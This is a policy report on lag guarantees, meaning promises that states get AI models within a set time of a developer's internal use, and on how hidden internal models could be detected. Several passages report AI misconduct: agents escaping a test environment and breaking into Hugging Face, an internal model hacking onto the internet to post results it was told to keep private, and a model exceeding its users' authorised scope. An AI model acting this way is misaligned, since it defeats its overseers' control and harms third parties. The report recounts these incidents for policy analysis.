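# Guaranteed access to AI at a fixed lag behind a developer's undisclosed internal models

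## What a guaranteed lag promises and what the recipient cannot see

A lag guarantee is a promise that a state will get access to an AI model, or to one just as capable, within a set time after the model's developer reaches a stated milestone with it. For example, the state might get access no later than 180 days after the company's own staff begin to work with the model. In return, the state agrees not to develop frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, which only a few companies can train.

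The recipient is the state that receives access. The developer is the company that trains and holds the models, and the guarantor is the government that backs the promise, usually that of the developer's home country. A developer's internal frontier is the most capable model it has, whether or not anyone outside the company knows of it. Internal deployment means that the developer's staff or systems use a model for real work, which can begin long before any release.

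Let F(t) be the capability of the developer's best internal model on day t, and R(t) the capability of the best model the recipient can use that day. A guaranteed lag of L days, counted from internal deployment, is a promise that R(t) ≥ F(t − L) on every day t. The recipient can measure R by testing the model it has. It cannot measure F for any day, past or present, so it cannot check the inequality on its own.

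### Who has proposed the bargain

Offering access to AI as an inducement is an established idea in research on benefit sharing, meaning efforts to spread AI's economic and social gains across borders. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the options into sharing the inputs to AI development, access to finished systems, and money. One motive it gives is strategic, as leading states could tie access to compliance with safety protocols. It also warns that a powerful state could use the same arrangement to coerce a weaker one. A summary under the same title by Clare, Manning and Dennis adds that sharing might calm a race by making losing it seem less damaging, which is close to the reasoning behind a lag guarantee. The summary does not specify how old a model may be when the recipient gets it, or how anyone would establish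 what the developer was using in the meantime.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations. To attract other states, it suggests benefits such as security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". A lag guarantee is meant for a world in which at least one developer keeps advancing. Lag would matter less under this treaty, because AI progress would largely stop and no developer could pull far ahead.

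In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Anton Leicht makes the proposal closest to a contract. He suggests that US allies offer American companies good terms for data centres, including cheap or dedicated power, in return for "contractual guarantees to always provide frontier capabilities". A company that reneged would lose power to its data centre, and Washington would anger domestic firms if it tried to force a cut-off. This gives the recipient some leverage, which the proposals in the benefit-sharing papers mostly lack. But Leicht does not say how much delay "always" allows, or whether "frontier" covers models the developer has not disclosed. A company could sell its best public model, keep a better one in-house for months, and still claim to have met the guarantee.

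Researchers disagree about how much the recipient gives up in the bargain. Leicht's companion essay, *Import Imperatives*, argues that no country besides the United States and China has the capital, energy, chips and talent to reach the frontier. If he is right, a middle power that promises not to try is giving up little and should expect only modest terms in return. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, reach the opposite conclusion for states that act together. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than those two, and they think pooled computing power could support a competitive model within a few years. On that view, a promise to stay out of such a partnership is a large concession. They also consider importing closed models a poor alternative, because the systems are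 "several months behind" and the supplier can restrict them. The computing figures support Leicht's view, since *A Blueprint* puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at about 75% and the EU's at 5%. But the threat of forming a partnership could still give states some bargaining power, even if the partnership itself might not succeed.

Agreements now in force contain no obvious lag clause for a negotiator to copy. In November 2026 the United Arab Emirates and other members of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (The National, 2026) describes it as concerning the protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure, and mentions neither access to models nor a lag. Leicht regards the UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal as perhaps the closest thing to a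 proper framework for importing AI, but it had stalled when he wrote. He finds most of OpenAI's "Stargate" deals with individual countries too limited to supply a national economy. A confidential contract between a ministry and a developer could still contain a lag clause.

### Access in 2026

In 2026, states had access to AI at someone else's discretion. In April the San Francisco company Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company judged it too risky for general release and limited it to roughly 50 organisations, most of them American, which use it to find and patch weaknesses under a programme called Project Glasswing. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere asked for access, or at least a briefing.

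Semafor reported that Anthropic denied EU regulators access to Mythos, while OpenAI said it would give the EU its latest model. Three Japanese banks reportedly got Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing suggests that diplomacy helped, but the only evidence is the order of events in a short news item.

Anthropic then expanded Glasswing. Business Standard, citing the Financial Times, gave a figure of 150 organisations in more than 15 countries but left unclear whether that was the new total or the number added. The list included India, Japan, South Korea and much of western Europe, as well as NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic chose participants by its own test of whether a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. Many were companies, including Samsung and the payments network SWIFT. The scheme gave states as such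 no right to the model and no date by which they would have one.

In June the US government showed that it could override Anthropic's choices. The company had just released Fable 5 for general use. Fable 5 was a version of its newer Mythos 5 with the same underlying capabilities and more safeguards. On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model abroad or to any foreign person. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter as imposing this requirement "until further notice". Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered the company's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched both models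 off for everyone, including Americans.

The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Anthropic replied that the technique behind the order had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find too. The order's legal basis was also uncertain, since export-control experts pointed out that customers generally use these models remotely, on the developer's computers, and that the export regulations do not control remote access. That doubt does little to help a recipient, because Anthropic complied the same day and lawyers would have needed far longer to resolve it.

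On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for what his letter called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that these were more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Foreign participants had to wait. The department then lifted the controls in full on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the return of access to 1 July, 19 days after the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick attached commitments to the release, including cooperation with the government on future models, and reserved the power to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

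Reports in July described a more settled role for Washington. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, wrote that Washington decides which NATO allies may use Mythos-class models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a repost of a CNBC story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration now picks which companies get new models. It also includes a White House official's reply that the government does not approve private releases. Both statements can be true if the administration controls access through requests rather than formal approvals. OpenAI, for example, limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because the government asked.

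Because of the June order, a lag guarantee backed only by the developer would have failed on 12 June, even if the developer had meant to keep it. The recipient therefore also needs a guarantor's signature, and the most likely guarantor is the government that issued the order.

### Existence, capability and date

After a cut-off like the one in June, users know within hours that they have lost the model. If a developer breaks a lag guarantee by keeping quiet about a stronger model, the recipient's service keeps working and the recipient has no sign that anything is wrong. The recipient cannot see that the stronger model exists, how capable it is, or when the developer began to use it.

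This section and later ones use a hypothetical model, K, as an example. The developer's staff first use K for real work on 1 March. An outside body tests it from 10 April, and the developer announces it on 1 June. The recipient is guaranteed access at a lag of 180 days.

Until 10 April, nobody outside the developer needs to know that K exists. The recipient keeps using an older model, J, and has no grounds for complaint, because as far as it can tell J is the best model that exists. If the developer never announced K and kept it for its own research, this could last indefinitely. Under an executive order that Sobhan describes, American developers can voluntarily offer certain frontier models to the US government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, so a government that guaranteed access could learn of K before the state to which it made the promise.

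Once the recipient has heard of K, it still has to find out what K can do. The developer might describe K as a minor update to J, or as a specialised tool that falls outside the promise. It might also deliver a more heavily restricted version and call it equal. This could happen without any lie. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share their underlying capabilities, but Fable 5's safeguards block a range of cybersecurity work that Mythos 5 will do. Whether Fable 5 counts as the equal of Mythos 5 depends on which model the parties measure the recipient's lag against (the reference model) and on how they agreed to compare the two.

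The recipient needs evidence that an internal model exists, how capable it is, and when staff first used it. The date can stay hidden even when the other two facts are public. If the developer announces model K on 1 June, the public learns that K exists and roughly how good it is, but the evidence that staff had been using it since 1 March is in the developer's internal records and its employees' memories. A leaked model name would prove that a model exists but not how capable it is, and a benchmark score would not show when staff first used it.

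### What the hidden date is worth

If the 180 days run from internal deployment, K is due on 28 August. If they run from the announcement, K is due on 28 November, 92 days later. The event that starts the count is called the clock event, and the parties could choose others. In the notation above, counting from the announcement changes the promise to R(t) ≥ F(t − L − h), where h is the time between first internal use and announcement. For K, h is 92 days and the real lag is 272 days. The recipient knows L because it negotiated it, but the developer controls h. The next section covers how long developers have held models back.

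A delivery on 28 November would look punctual to a recipient that believed internal use had begun on 1 June. But it would be worth less than the recipient had bargained for, and might be worth little. Leicht puts "fast followers" such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek six to nine months behind the frontier, partly because they train on the outputs of leading models. A lag of 180 days is at about the short end of that range, and one of 272 days is at about the long end. The comparison is rough, since such estimates generally measure the gap to public models, and the gap to an internal frontier would be wider. Even so, a state that gave up its own programme would want to do clearly better than it could by waiting for a fast follower's model.

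A lag in days can also be converted into a gap in capability. The usual measure is the task horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. If the horizon at the frontier doubles every D days, the horizon of a recipient's model that is d days behind is smaller by a factor of 2^(d/D). With a doubling every four months, a 92-day lag gives a factor of about 1.7, so when the frontier model can handle ten-hour tasks, the recipient's can handle tasks of about six hours. With a doubling every 89 days, the factor is about 2.

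| Days behind | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 180 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 272 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

The three rates are competing estimates from a short record. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019 in its January 2026 report *Time Horizon 1.1*. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated roughly four months in May 2026, using a stricter version of the horizon that requires success in 80% of attempts. METR has since corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. It also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, and the strongest models had reached that level by the spring of 2026. A negotiator who wants a single figure for the effect of a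 92-day slip should probably use the four-month rate and treat the others as the range.

Even a correct rate is only an average. Horizons grow smoothly on a chart, but a single model can introduce a particular ability, and a state that gets a model like Mythos 92 days late has to defend its networks without it during that time.

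## How long developers have kept their strongest models in-house

A model's hold time is the time between its first internal deployment and its first availability to anyone outside the developer. Model K's hold time is 40 days if the body testing it from 10 April counts as an outsider, and 92 days if the count runs to the announcement on 1 June. The longer figure matters more to a recipient, because a tester bound to secrecy cannot share or mention the model.

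Developers rarely publish the date when they began using a model internally. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers usually deploy models internally for "weeks or months" before a possible release. The other evidence is scattered dates, most of which show only that staff had a model by a certain day, so most of the hold times below are minimums.

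### Models that reached outside users

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its system card, which describes the model's tests, abilities and safeguards. It announced GPT-4 about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. By the strict definition the hold time was close to zero, because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the model that same August. Some of the public also used GPT-4 before the announcement without knowing it, through Microsoft's new Bing search engine. Microsoft had opened Bing to some users on 7 February, and confirmed on the day of the announcement that it ran on GPT-4. A state with a 180-day lag counted from the announcement would have received GPT-4 on 10 September 2023, more than a year after training ended.

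According to Maheshwari and colleagues, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for "at least six weeks" before announcing it in April 2026. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) dates its test of an early version to March, so one outside body had access before the announcement. When the hold ended depends on which customers are counted. The Glasswing organisations got Mythos Preview in April, but ordinary customers got no model of that class until the more restricted Fable 5 in June, more than ten weeks after Anthropic's staff did.

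GPT-6 Astra has the shortest documented in-house period of the recent flagship models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI announced this on 7 August, so its staff were working with the model by then. It began releasing the model 27 days later, on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

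A change at OpenAI will make future hold times look shorter than they are. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that staff may not use a new model until it has passed tests of whether it behaves as intended. These tests delay the start of internal deployment, which shortens the measured hold even though outsiders do not get the model any sooner.

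### Models that outsiders heard of first

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Acharya and Delaney note in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August while planning to keep the olympiad model in-house for months. A state that received GPT-5 on launch day would therefore have had OpenAI's newest product but not its best mathematics model. The olympiad model may not have been better at anything else, and it is unclear which later product, if any, contained it.

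OpenAI publicised a mathematical result by a second model, an "internal general-purpose model", about two months before it disclosed problems with that model. Its post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reported that the model had failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes one case. Staff had told the model to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the public code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access for staff.

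Transformer calculates that at least ten weeks passed between the GitHub incident and its disclosure, so OpenAI was using the model internally by about 11 May at the latest. Staff were also using it for real work. An OpenAI employee who writes online as Roon called it a "well loved system" and said that taking it down came "at expense to internal acceleration". But the pause complicates the count, because during it OpenAI's staff had no more use of the model than a recipient did.

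The Hugging Face incident accidentally revealed that OpenAI had an unreleased model stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to Fortune and OpenAI's technical report. The next day, OpenAI announced that the agents had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of cyber skills, according to Transformer. They ran on versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and on "an even more capable pre-release model".

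The public learned from that phrase that the model existed and that it outranked GPT-5.6 Sol. If the agents had stayed inside the test environment, OpenAI would have had little reason to mention the model. Outside investigators later examined the incident, and the section on inspections covers their access. The announcement did not name the model. GPT-6 Astra, which came out 54 days after the attack began, would fit the description, but another model might too. The incident also did not reveal when internal deployment began, since a model being tested is not yet doing real work for its developer.

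In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and on 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same model. The Next Web's headline was *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) still described the model behind "hundreds of math proofs" as unreleased, at least 55 days after the September claim.

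Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had given its models open problems for over a year, which is a clue to when the work started. After one upgrade, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. The upgraded model, or a closely related one, probably produced the manuscripts. The public account doesn't date the upgrade, though anyone who could read the thread could probably date it to within a few days.

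OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public under that name. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped a public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users authorised in internal tests. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 50 days after the report. GPT-6.2 Astra may be a repaired GPT-6.1 or a separate model. Depending on which it is, a recipient would date the start of the hold several weeks earlier or later.

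The table also includes an unreleased "research" version of Claude. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used it in a proof he or she presented of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz calls it a "claimed" proof in Lean, a language that lets software check each step.

| Model | First public evidence | In-house by | Announced | First outside access | Hold time | Who says so |
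|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | By March 2023 | August 2022 (end of training) | 14 March 2023 | Testers from August 2022; Bing users from 7 February 2023 | Five to six months to Bing users, about seven to announcement | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Olympiad model | July 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025, as a contest result | Unclear | Months planned; end unknown | Acharya and Delaney |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By April 2026 | At least six weeks before announcement | April 2026 | METR in March; about 50 organisations in April | At least 42 days to announcement | Maheshwari and colleagues, METR |
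| Long-horizon model | May 2026 | About 11 May 2026 | May 2026, as a mathematical result | None reported | At least 70 days by 20 July | OpenAI, Transformer |
| Stronger model in the Hugging Face attack | 21 July 2026 | 11 July 2026, under test | 21 July 2026, unnamed | None reported | Unknown; 54 days or more if it was GPT-6 Astra | Transformer |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Customers from 3 September | At least 27 days to release | OpenAI, Reuters |
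| Model behind the 722 manuscripts | September 2026 | September 2026 | September 2026, as a mathematical result | None reported | At least 55 days by 24 November | The Next Web, Mills |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | 28 September 2026, under test | Release shelved | None reported | Open | Reuters |
| "Research" version of Claude | November 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026, as a proof | None reported | Open | Mills |

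If a recipient's 180 days ran from a model's announcement, the real lag would be at least 222 days for a model held as long as Mythos Preview. For one held as long as GPT-4, it would be between 375 and 405 days, depending on when in August 2022 GPT-4's training ended.

### The November 2026 report on OpenAI and Anthropic

The broadest claim about the present gap comes from the Axios report in which Mills described the two mathematical models. More than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that both companies hold unreleased models "far more powerful than what they've already released publicly", and that both have struggled to make these models safe enough to release. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new models altogether.

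An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that stronger models exist. Both replies also suggest that developers may keep models in-house for longer, since a developer that spends more time on safety before release will usually have the model in-house during that time.

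OpenAI's manuscripts and the Riemann proof show that the unreleased models exist and are strong in mathematics. The Axios report's broader claim that they are "far more powerful" comes only from unnamed sources, who want their employer to slow down and so have a reason to stress how strong its models are. Other coverage, such as Business Today's retelling of the Axios account, adds little confirmation.

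According to the report, some people in the field would keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Under a lag guarantee, a recipient might then get an application built on model K but not K itself, and the developer could present this as access.

### Evidence that the lead is small

The best evidence for a small lead is a chart in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, five days after the GPT-6.2 system card. The chart shows how well OpenAI's models, including one it has not released, predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It plots each model's log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions.

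In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to the released models' log-perplexity, which fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the 2026 rate, the internal model is roughly two months of progress ahead of GPT-6.2. That is close to the documented holds of one to two months, and much less than "far more powerful" might suggest. However, the estimate depends heavily on which rate is used. At the earlier rate, the same difference would have taken about 14 months.

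The measure also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later training stages and from teaching models to reason at length. The chart could also place an internal model close to GPT-6.2 even if the internal model is well ahead in practice. OpenAI chose which internal model to plot, and Mowshowitz notes that it admits its test set is small. He also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

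Frequent releases are better evidence that holds are short. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, and had planned another release in between. A company on that schedule cannot keep each flagship in-house for half a year unless it has several in progress at once. It may well have several, since the chart already included a successor within a week of GPT-6.2's system card. Short holds therefore do not close the gap, because a new internal model soon replaces the one just released.

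A negotiator can reasonably estimate that OpenAI's internal models were two months ahead of its released ones in late 2026, though there is a real chance that the lead was longer. There is no comparable chart for Anthropic, only the six-week figure for Mythos Preview and the accounts of unnamed sources.

### What the record leaves out

The table lists only models that became known because the developer publicised them, something went wrong, or a journalist found out, so it would miss any others. Staff probably use unlisted models for routine work on code and experiments, and a recipient should worry about these most because they help to build their successors. Transformer reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months.

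Developers also have reasons to keep quiet. Pachocki wrote that publishing the perplexity figures "took some consideration" because they show competitors where OpenAI stands. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticises companies for developing models in secret and announcing them only on release, but concedes that secrecy gives some protection against theft.

The available dates also make the time a model spent in-house look too short. That time runs from the day staff first use the model to the day outsiders get it, but an observer who counts from the first public evidence of the model misses any earlier internal use. If the model is still in-house, the observer can count only the days from that evidence until now. OpenAI staff first used the long-horizon model some time before the GitHub incident, but nobody outside the company knows how long before.

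A different bias makes long holds look more common than they are. A model released after five days never makes news as a hidden model, whereas one kept in-house for a year has all that time to leak or misbehave. The average hold time in the table would therefore be a poor guide to the typical model. The table's minimums are more useful, because a clause has to work even with delays that long.

### Late, weakened and never released

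In the first case, the developer releases K late but with its full capabilities. The recipient can work out how many days it lost once it learns when internal use began. GPT-4 was released this way, as was Mythos Preview to the organisations that got it in April 2026.

The developer might instead release K on time in a weakened form, much as Fable 5 is a restricted version of Mythos 5. Restrictions can also differ between users of a single model. OpenAI says in its Astra safety overview that it trained the model so that it can be made more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk. A recipient could therefore get a model with the right name on time while the lag on the blocked abilities kept growing. Counting days from the delivery of K would miss this, so detecting it would require comparing what the two versions can do.

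If the developer never releases K, a lag counted from release never starts, so a promise of "K within 180 days of release" is worthless however long staff use K. The inequality R(t) ≥ F(t − L) still protects the recipient in principle, because any model as good as K would satisfy it, and a later model may have the shelved model's abilities. If GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra in every respect, a recipient that got GPT-6.2 in November lost only the weeks in between. If GPT-6.1 was better at some tasks, the recipient is still behind on those, and it cannot test GPT-6.1 because OpenAI never released it. If OpenAI and Anthropic settle on internal-only use, this situation would become normal for their strongest models.

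## What releases and evaluation reports reveal about unreleased models

A recipient can collect evidence about unreleased models without the developer's help. Developers publish system cards, outside evaluators report what they tested and when, companies publicise results from models they have not released, and some accidents become public. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also published charts that include unreleased models. The table lists what each signal can reveal about a model's existence, its capability and the day staff began using it.

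| Signal | Existence | Capability | First internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in system cards | Usually only at release | Good for the released version | Latest possible day; the end of training can give an earliest day |
| Outside evaluators' test dates | Often public only after the announcement | A minimum, if the evaluator tested an early version | Latest possible day |
| Results from unnamed models | Strong evidence | One field only | Latest possible day |
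| Incident reports and leaks | Strong evidence | Sometimes a ranking against a known model | Latest possible day |
| Developers' training charts | Strong evidence, for the models they include | Partial | A month at best |
| Share of research done by AI | Weak hint | Weak hint | Nothing |
| Computing capacity | Only what the developer could have trained | A loose upper limit | An earliest day, in principle |

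### Counting back from a public date

Suppose staff first use a model on day u, the earliest public evidence of this use dates from day e, and outsiders first get the model on day a. The evidence cannot be older than the use, so u ≤ e, and the hold time a − u is at least a − e. Older evidence raises this minimum.

When the developer announces model K on 1 June, the recipient may learn that an outside body had been testing it since 10 April. If staff were using K by then, the hold was at least 52 days. A leaked staff message about working with K, dated 20 March, would raise this minimum to 73 days, still below the true figure of 92.

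The tracking page *GPT 6* quotes a 1 August statement in which OpenAI credits mathematical results to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". That raises GPT-6 Astra's minimum hold from 27 days to 33, and the work behind the results must have begun before the statement.

If a system card gives the date training ended, that date sets an upper limit on how long staff could have used the finished model before its announcement. GPT-4's training ended in August 2022, so staff had the finished version for at most 225 days. They could have had access for longer if they used a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

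### METR's test of Mythos Preview

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the model could work for "at least" 16 hours, which put it "at the upper end of what [METR] can measure without new tasks". The result is a minimum because METR's tasks were too short to find the model's limit and the version Anthropic later used may have been stronger.

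METR dates the test to March but does not give the day, so the cautious assumption is 31 March. The announcement came in April, so the test date alone could prove a hold of as little as one day. If the recipient counts to the release of Fable 5, the first model of that class for ordinary customers, the hold is at least 62 days, even if Anthropic released it on 1 June.

The developer's own account gives a longer delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic by Tech Trenches, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October that it had held Mythos back from February to June. That implies a delay of at least 93 days, a month more than can be proved from METR's date. A recipient counting 180 days from 31 March would expect Mythos by 27 September, but if staff were using it by the end of February, it was due by 27 August. Amodei was writing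 months later, in defence of the company's record, and he did not give an exact day either.

An evaluator's test date shows that a version of the model existed, but using it to date internal use also requires assuming that staff were using the model by then. That assumption is probably safe for Mythos, given the separate evidence of six weeks' internal use before the announcement. It will be less safe for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI now requires alignment tests before staff may use a new model, and an outside evaluator could be testing it while those tests are under way.

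METR published its result in May, after the announcement. A recipient could use the date to reconstruct what had happened but not to anticipate it.

### Unnamed models, leaks and a missing release

Leaks can give outsiders early warning of an unreleased model. *AI #162* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one that revealed Mythos before Anthropic announced it. Outsiders learned that the company had a model larger than Opus, then its biggest line, and believed it to be a "step change in cyber capabilities". The leak was good evidence that the model existed and a fair guide to its strengths, but outsiders still did not know when staff had begun to use it.

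Results that a developer credits to an unnamed model reveal about as much, but a recipient may not be able to tell two models apart. OpenAI's internal Astra produced mathematical results by 1 August, and an unreleased model wrote the 722 manuscripts of October. Free Press Journal puts the model behind OpenAI's breakthrough results at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761. These could all be versions of one pretrained model, or of two or three. Mills still called the model that wrote the manuscripts unreleased a week after GPT-6.2's system card came out, which suggests that the two differ at least in their later training. A recipient that treats separate models as one will count the lag from too early a date and wrongly accuse the developer, while a recipient that treats one model as several will count from too late a date and lose days.

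An announced model that never comes out may still be in use inside the company. In 2024 Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year", then removed the wording from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* gives two explanations. Bloomberg had reported that the timetable was slipping at a time when large training runs were disappointing the leading developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis said that Anthropic had finished the model, that it performed well, and that the company was using it to generate training data and judge outputs for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If SemiAnalysis was right, Anthropic had deployed the model internally, and customers received only a product it had helped to train. Outsiders could not tell which account was correct. Dated copies of developers' model pages would still help a recipient, because it could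 notice a deleted promise and ask the developer about that specific model.

Accidents such as the Hugging Face attack have provided some of the clearest evidence about unreleased models, but the developer usually decides when to publish and how much detail to give.

### OpenAI's perplexity chart

The estimate that OpenAI's internal models were about two months ahead in late 2026 rests on the chart that Pachocki published on 22 November. Written out in full, the chart's measure, log-perplexity (also called cross-entropy loss), is:

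log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to N

N is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in a test text that the model did not train on. The vertical bar means that the model predicts each token from those before it. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* explains that a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing the next token from ten equally likely candidates. OpenAI's figures put GPT-3.5 at a log-perplexity of about 0.99, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 candidates. GPT-4 is at about 0.91, or 2.5 candidates, and the model behind the mathematical results is at about 0.76, or 2.1 candidates.

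Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as this number falls. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully in written steps, and models below 0.8 showed what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan replied on 4 December as Anthropic's chief science officer. He compares OpenAI's log-perplexities with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply, gives the scores in the table below.

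| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Unknown |

The last row shows that the unreleased model exists and that its pretraining went better than GPT-6.2's. The difference of 0.029 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 3% higher on average than GPT-6.2 does. This difference is about a fifth of the whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2.

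The November date in the chart shows that the pretrained model existed by then, but not that staff were using it. A developer can measure log-perplexity as soon as pretraining ends. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, comes later, so the model may still be months from doing useful work. The recipient would still need to know when staff began using it.

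The capability scores show how much later training can add. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same log-perplexity, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, finds that the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress. A recipient that had seen only the models' log-perplexity would have thought o3 about as capable as GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 more capable than o3, although GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 on the index.

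The test data is a further weakness. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code. Code is a reasonable test for a model that will write software, but a narrow one, and other text could give different results. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark covering 546 English and code domains because a single perplexity figure on mixed text doesn't show how well a model fits each kind.

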